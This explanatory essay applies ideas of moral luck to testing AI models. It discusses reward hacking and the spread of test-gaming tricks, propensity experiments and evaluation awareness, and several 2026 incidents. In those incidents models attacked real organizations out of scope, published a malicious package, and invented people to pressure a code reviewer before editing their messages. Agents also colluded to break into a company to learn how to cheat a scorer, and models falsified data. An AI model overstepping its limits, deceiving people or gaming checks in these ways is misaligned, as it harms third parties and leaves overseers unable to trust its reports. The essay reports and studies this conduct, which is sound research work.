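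Suppose that honest attempts pass the tests 60% of the time and trick code passes 95% of the time, and that the model starts by using the trick in 1% of attempts. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the odds of the trick by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after n rounds = (1 / 99) × (0.95 / 0.60)ⁿ

After ten rounds, about half of the attempts are tricks, and after twenty rounds, 99% are. This calculation does not assume that the model wants to deceive anybody.

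A developer can instead reward the process by scoring the steps of the work as well as the result. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of honest attempts, whether or not they pass the tests, and misses 20% of the tricks. The odds of the trick are then multiplied by 0.20 / 0.90 each round, and its share falls from 1% to about 0.2% after the first. This applies Enoch's rule for the basketball coach to training. But if more than 90% of tricks got past the reviewer, they would be rewarded more often than honest work and spread as before, and the model would also learn to make bad work look good.

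In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school mathematics problems, comparing feedback on the final answer alone with feedback on each step. The two made models about equally accurate, and feedback on the answer took less human labour. But more of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning unless the researchers used feedback on the steps, or a learned reward that imitated it. A right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a small case of resultant luck, and scoring only the answers does not reveal it. A reviewer can check each step of a mathematics solution, but it is harder to say which steps were sound when an agent has spent a day changing a company's software.

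Finished models can game tests in the same way that models can game rewards during training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cybersecurity exercises in which they must find a hidden sequence of characters by permitted means. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that got the sequence by breaking the rules would seem to have solved the exercise, so AISI reads the records by hand before publishing a score.

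### Changing one circumstance at a time

AISI also measures propensities. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated settings in which a model could do something that people would disapprove of. In one, the model decides which messages a chief executive sees, and one message recommends shutting the model down. The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently, ran 23 models more than 600,000 times and recorded how often each model did what people would disapprove of.

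Six of the features are "strategic", meaning they affect whether misbehaving would serve some goal. For example, the people in the story might have aims that conflict with the model's, or might plan to review what it does. The other six include the date of the story, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to consult people when in doubt.

The researchers estimated the odds of misbehaviour with this formula:

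odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b depends on the model and the setting, and each c depends on the state of one feature. Because the terms add inside the exponential, each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A feature that doubles the odds moves a rate of 1% to about 2%, 33% to 50%, and 96% to 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer measuring effects this way to counting percentage points, since a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in a model's conduct than a rise from 50% to 54%.

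AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving a model an explicit goal and putting its goal in conflict with people's each raised the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Telling a model not to do things that people would disapprove of also had a large effect. The strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour overall, and for between 30% and 70% in most individual models. AISI warns that a different choice of features would have changed the split. The split also doesn't measure how much was luck, because all twelve features were circumstances that somebody else had arranged for the model.

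The experiment does bear on what a model is trying to do, because one of the strategic features it varies is whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, such as keeping the model in service. Varying this feature applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention directly to a model, without relying on the model's self-reports. But AISI admits it cannot tell why a conflict of goals makes models misbehave more. A model might be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict might simply draw the model's attention to the message it could suppress.

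The researchers typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of these settings, and had to change the settings until some appeared. This can lead to a mistake they call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a story in which the model is under threat, and the model has a 2% chance of misbehaving in any run of any version. If she runs each version 50 times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version produces three or more cases, a rate of 6% or higher. If she then removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably drop back towards 2%. She may conclude that the threat had caused the misbehaviour, when she had chosen the version because of a lucky result. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each change on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

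### The simulations of September 2026

A supply-chain attack harms users by damaging software that their systems rely on. On 28 September 2026, AISI published simulations that tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out such attacks without being asked. The model had to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise that earlier attempts had failed, and the simulation made it look as if the model had been given internet access by accident. Other language models made up the response to every command, so the model could not reach any real system. AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

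Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, the oldest of the three, never did, though AISI ran it fewer times. Nobody got hurt in any run, so resultant luck plays no part in the comparison, and the figures describe what the models tend to do in this situation.

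The rate fell sharply when AISI changed the instructions to say that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs before the change and 4 of 49 after it, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a separate, larger count by AISI that shows the same drop. The system card also reports a test by Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deception in AI models, in which Astra sometimes falsified data in a simulated research job. In a second version, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do. The counts in the table come from different tests, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

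| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Original instructions | Changed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, count in the system card | 60 of 499 (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| AISI, later count | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |
| Apollo Research, falsified data | 17 of 10,000 (0.17%) | 0 of 20,000 |

Chance cannot explain Apollo's result. At a rate of 0.17%, the 20,000 runs with the explanation should have produced about 34 cases.

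A company that wrote one clear sentence and a company that forgot to write it could therefore see the same model behave very differently. The company that forgot would see the attack and might conclude that it had bought a worse product, while the other might think its product was safe. Both would be judging the model's character by behavior that depended partly on their own instructions.

The ranking of models can also change with the situation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, and had both models redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra was about half as likely as Sol to misbehave in everyday work but more than four times as likely to attack in AISI's simulation.

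Whether Astra is the more dangerous model depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose that conditions like AISI's arise in one job out of 10,000. Astra would then carry out about 3 attacks per 100,000 jobs and Sol fewer than one. Based on OpenAI's figures, Astra would also get about 63 flags per 100,000 ordinary tasks and Sol 135. Astra would still misbehave less often in total, but one attack on widely used software could do more harm than all the rest. The estimate also assumes that the filters are off. A developer can weight each situation by how likely its customers are to create it, whereas Zimmerman had to count even remote situations, though the weights are still guesses.

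The records of the runs also contain mixed evidence about something like quality of will. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. According to the system card, in a sample of runs chosen because they were likely to go out of bounds, Astra's reasoning always discussed the limits of the task, so it had not overlooked the rules in those runs. A person who asks permission, knows that nobody has answered and goes ahead anyway shows some regard for the rule, but not enough.

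### One harmful act in 100,000 runs

Testers who do not know which conditions bring out a harmful act may have to rely on running the model many times. If an act occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p is one in 100,000.

| Runs | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
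| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A developer who runs 1,000 tests will almost certainly see nothing, but by the time customers have used the model a million times, it will almost certainly have caused harm, with ten cases expected. If a hundred developers each tested the same model this way, about one would see the act and could fix it before release, although the other ninety-nine would have been just as careful.

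The developers aren't to blame for missing what 1,000 tests could not show, but they are to blame for concluding too much from them. A thousand clean runs are good evidence only against misbehavior rates above about 3 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would have a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in those runs. A rate just below this would mean nearly 3,000 harmful acts in a million uses. Someone who released the model on the strength of those tests took a risk they could have calculated beforehand, whether or not anything went wrong afterwards.

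Counting failures also wastes information. A language model computes a probability for everything it might write, so researchers can sometimes find out how likely a harmful answer was even when the model did not give it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) builds on this idea by estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the worrying behavior. It then uses only the highest of these probabilities to project how high the highest would be among many more prompts.

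Suppose that the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 10 prompts, one in 100,000 among 100 and one in 10,000 among 1,000. If it keeps rising tenfold each time the number of prompts does, somebody among a million users will send a prompt that gets the harmful answer one time in ten, although none of the 1,000 test prompts may ever have produced it. The forecast assumes that the trend continues and that users send the same sort of prompts as testers, which isn't true of users who are trying to get a harmful answer.

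Opponents of moral luck would want an observer to have elicitation probabilities. Nobody can measure how close a driver came to hitting a child on the nights when the crossing was empty, so people judge him by whether he hit one. But a model's near miss can count against it as much as an equally probable harm that happened.

### When the model suspects a test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving in tests as it would in use. In the AISI simulations, Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that its targets did not exist, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI does not know to what extent this was the case. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls the model's awareness that it may be in a test the main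 limitation of its results.

Suspicion could raise or lower the rate. A model that believes someone is watching may behave better than usual, which makes a good result weak evidence. If it believes it is in an exercise, it may be more reckless than usual, and the test then overstates the danger. Such a model is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes a real system for a fake one, as models from other developers have done before going out of bounds. Testers do not control whether a model thinks its situation is real, although that belief is part of the circumstances in which it acts.

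OpenAI has tried to measure how often its models suspect they are being evaluated. In its simulation of past Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI had another model try to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

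Apollo's tests were less convincing to the model. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. This weakens the finding about the falsified data, because the explanation of the harm may have given Astra a reason to be honest or made the job look more like a test of honesty.

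These figures count only the suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning much better than earlier models, so a model may suspect a test without any sign of it in the record. The problem seems to be growing, since the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

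Philosophers have a version of this difficulty with imagined cases, because readers who are told that two drivers were equally careless may still suspect that they were not. That suspicion distorts the readers' verdict, whereas a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the conduct that people are judging. Testers can make the simulations more realistic, as OpenAI did by starting from real tasks, but they also have to think of the right situations to simulate. AISI took its scenario from attacks that models had already carried out, and it regards finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown as an open technical problem.

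## Incidents in which models were wrong about their circumstances

In 2026, several models attacked real organizations while writing in their reasoning that they were in an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three such cases.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had begun searching its records a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In each of the six, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet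 access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, which built the environments, had misunderstood each other. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the text.

The models had no control over what the testers told them, so this is a kind of luck in circumstances. Unlike the camp officer and the man in Argentina, whose situations differed from each other, the models were in a situation that differed from the one the testers had described.

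### Three models with the same false information

Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real company's website, and when the model could not reach the fictional company, it attacked the real one. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

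Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, and never revised this conclusion. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it about an hour later.

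The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped on its own.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings around a model. Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones, but said that Mythos 5 had gone too far whatever it believed. It was cautiously encouraged by the third and newest model, but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

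Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this verdict. By then the company had found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, bringing the total to seven runs. It now blamed the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's stated beliefs.

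### Judging by the damage

Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact. The model took passwords and other credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to the later assessment, deleted records. Yet in September the company was most concerned about Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 had little influence over who installed its package. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in isolation to check them for malicious code. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to enter the company's database. If ordinary programmers had installed the package first, the damage might have been much worse, although Mythos 5 would have done and thought the same things up to that point. Anyone who judges the models by results must rank Opus 4.7 first and accept that the ranking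 depends on who happened to be updating their software during that hour.

### Judging by what the models believed

A false belief normally excuses an agent if the act would have been all right had the belief been true. If Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, then as far as it knew, it was attacking imaginary companies, as the testers had asked. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but thought the target was part of the exercise, like a locksmith hired to test a lock who goes to the wrong house. By this standard, all three models are nearly blameless, and the fault lies with the people who gave them false information. Keshet would say that a language model needs no excuse because it cannot be blamed, but a developer can still use this test to find out whether the problem was the information or the model.

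It is hard to establish what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic replayed its run up to various points and inserted questions. At one point the researchers asked for the probability that its target was real, and the model said 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its plans only 7% of the time. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its operators would not read the answer.

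Some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. They also show why it is risky to judge an agent only by its beliefs. An agent that could fit its beliefs to its plans, as Tomasik warned that people can, would always have an excuse.

### Judging by what they should have believed

The formula for blameworthiness lets us replace the probability an agent assigned with the one it should have assigned. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in its reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In the rest, it described what it saw as part of the simulation (72%)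 or ignored the question of whether it was real (27%).

So Mythos 5 could recognize the signs, but the 79% figure overstates what it should have concluded, because the separate copies had not read the prompt. The prompt said that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose that it justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and that each later sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After four independent signs, the probability that the internet was real would be 45%, and after six it would be 88%. The actual signs were not independent, since a thorough simulation would reproduce many of them together, so the probability should have risen more slowly. But the model took nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

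The internal research model did spend a long time testing this before it acted. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, a stranger belief than Mythos 5's, and Anthropic thinks its reading of the evidence was also biased. It later gave up the belief. Opus 4.7 almost never asked whether the company had agreed to take part, and a shared name is a poor reason to assume that it had.

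### Judging by how they responded to evidence

The experiments also show whether a belief led a model to act. Anthropic's researchers went to the point in the Mythos 5 record where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, edited what it had just seen, and let it continue many times. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays.

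This changed only when the model was told outright that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet. It then never published the package by the route it had been using, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 was therefore not willing to attack in all circumstances, but it treated any remaining doubt as permission. It resembles a hunter who shoots at a shape in the bushes just as readily when he suspects it is a person, and holds his fire only if somebody shouts that it is. He does not want to kill anyone, but his belief that the shape is a deer does little to excuse the shot, because he would have fired without it. Talbert would say that his disregard makes resentment fitting whether or not he hits someone.

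Another result makes the model look less like this hunter. The researchers reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. If the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once 90% of the time, but if it had taken three more steps since, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. This is closer to getting carried away than to indifference, though people do not usually accept getting carried away as an excuse.

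Opus 4.7 responded better than Mythos 5 to clues that nobody had authorized the attack, and went ahead much less often when researchers added them. Its mistaken belief about permission therefore partly explains why it attacked, which makes that belief a better excuse than Mythos 5's, even though Opus 4.7 did more damage.

The internal research model had the best record of the three, but when Anthropic replayed its run, the model continued the attack in most cases. The company now says that the model's decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". The model deserves credit for stopping if we judge it by the original run, but less if we judge it by its propensity, because it usually carried on. The hopeful comparison with older models in July rested on that single favourable run.

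### The 122 runs with live internet access

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. In this case, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, not through a misconfiguration, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. AISI's *Incident Report* says the aim was to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

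AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, 19 actions in all. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer who reviewed the code refused it. Mythos 5 had invented several people to pressure the volunteer and, when somebody challenged the code, had edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless.

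This is the mildest of the incidents in its results, since AISI found no harm from it, but it may be the worst in conduct because the model set out to deceive a particular person. AISI says that human vigilance only narrowly prevented success in several cases. Mythos 5 did not control the reviewer's caution, just as the shooter did not control the bird that flew into the bullet's path.

AISI couldn't say in its first report how far the model had thought it was in a fictional test, and later replayed the incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, invalidly, that the people it targeted were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models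 from other developers.

According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the model's progress to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model's faulty justifications also all erred in the same direction, and it never wrongly argued that a target was real.

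A model's errors could lean this way even if it didn't want to believe in the simulation. Training and testing consist mostly of simulated situations, so it could simply learn to assume that everything is simulated. The attacks that contradict the model's own answers are better evidence. But in each run the researchers either let the model continue or asked it about harm, so the copy that attacked may never have considered the question. That would suggest thoughtlessness more than contempt, though Adams would still count it as a fault if a model can have attitudes.

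Circumstances cannot fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. In a separate analysis reported in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that in a November test in deliberately weakened environments, the misuse rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and at most 1.6% for the latest Claude models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they detect that they are being tested.

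### A mistake that excuses nothing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also wrong about their circumstances, but their mistake does not excuse them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

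Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve because of an unintended fault in the test. They had worked out how to produce the answers in a way the test did not allow, and believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put a check of the records in place, so the agents could have handed in their answers without the attack.

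Nobody could have objected to Mythos 5's attack if it had been right about the simulation, but the agents would have been breaking into another company to learn how to cheat even if they had been right about the scoring program. The agents' false belief therefore explains what they did but doesn't excuse it.

Whether an agent gets an impossible task is a matter of luck in its circumstances. METR says that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, so an identical agent with a solvable task might have done nothing wrong. AISI also thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep, and some of its prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But in other runs the agents had all the instructions they needed and still went out of bounds.

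### The same conduct behind a closed door

Suppose that Irregular had sealed its machines properly and Mythos 5 had behaved the same way. Nobody would have been harmed, and probably nobody would have read the record, since Anthropic was searching for signs of internet access. If agents can be blamed only for their will, Mythos 5 deserves the same verdict in both cases.

But sealing the machines would also have removed most of the evidence that they were online. A model in a closed environment that believes its targets are imaginary is right, and has good reason to think so. The proper comparison for the Mythos 5 run is one in which a simulated internet gave the model the same grounds for doubt and it went ahead anyway. In runs of this kind that Anthropic built, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos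 5.1, about 30% of the time.

The newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such attacks as important evidence against a model. The incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 also stated that its environment was simulated before it attacked real systems. The risk is that testers will condemn a model for attacking a system it correctly recognized as simulated. They can reduce this risk by varying the evidence about whether the environment is real, as Anthropic did, and counting an attack most heavily against a model when its doubts about this don't change what it does.

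### The people who ran the tests

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, following an engineering custom of investigating accidents without blaming individuals. It listed precautions that would have made the incidents less likely, such as checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs as they came in and telling the model which systems it could attack. Whoever omitted these precautions also omitted them from many runs that did no harm, like the driver with neglected brakes on the nights when the crossing was empty. If only negligence counts, the seven bad runs add nothing to their fault. Otsuka would disagree, because these people could have declined the risk, whereas one of the companies they exposed to it was attacked only because it shared a name with an invented company.

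AISI took its risk knowingly. It says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. Willison, who blogs about software, found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters. He may be right, but he wrote this after the attacks and may have been influenced by hindsight bias. Investigators would need to know what testers could have expected in early July.

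The testers and the model should be judged separately, because blame for one does not reduce blame for the other. AISI (2026) investigated the model's conduct separately from AISI's own security failures, and holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, so a fault in the model does not excuse the people who relied on its good behaviour. Their carelessness also does not explain why one model went ahead under conditions in which others usually stopped. That difference comes from training. Anthropic, which is also responsible for the training, searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

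### Incidents and hazards

One public register, a monitor run by the OECD, sorts such cases by their results. It calls a case an incident if an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard if it only could have. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* labels the Anthropic case an incident because the harm is "realized, not just potential". An AI system wrote this explanation, and the site warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views. If AISI is right that its own case led to no harm, the same rule would make that case a hazard, although it involved the same model and the deception of a real person.

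This is a sensible way to record events, and people who want to know how much damage AI systems have done need such a count. It is misleading as a way to compare how dangerous two models are, because a model whose attacks a careful reviewer happened to stop would look safer than one whose attacks got through. The AI Incident Database, another register, lists the Anthropic case by the companies it harmed and dates it 30 July, the day of the announcement, although the intrusions had begun by April.

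### Who finds the cases and who writes them up

Registers and reports include only the cases that somebody noticed. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had made its own incident public. Anthropic's first search missed the case from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and reported no further cases as serious as the four.

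Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. To find how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance, we would also need to know how often a model came across a real system and left it alone, which Anthropic does not report. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 come closer to such a rate, though only for one difficult exercise with the filters off. The simulated tests of propensity are designed to measure these rates, but nothing in them is real.

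The developers also wrote most of the reports, and they had an interest in the verdict, because an operational failure is less embarrassing for a company that sells models than a fault in the model. Anthropic's revised verdict went against that interest, which makes it more credible than the first, but the size of the change shows how much an account can depend on which evidence its writers trust. A model's reasoning can also mislead its readers. When Anthropic tested new software that monitors its models' reasoning, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

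Outside investigators face some of the same limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where noted, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable, and the agents under investigation had falsified passages in about 7% of the records it evaluated. In October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic agreed to let METR publish assessments of Anthropic's incidents without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR's November report on Anthropic concerned the automation of AI research and, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its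 own development?* notes, is separate from its investigation of the attacks.

According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to answer whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances, which is Zimmerman's question about Georg and the truck. Investigators cannot answer it from the record of an incident, which shows only one course of events. They have to go back to some point in the incident, change what the model sees and run it again. This requires access to the model itself, which only its developer can give them.
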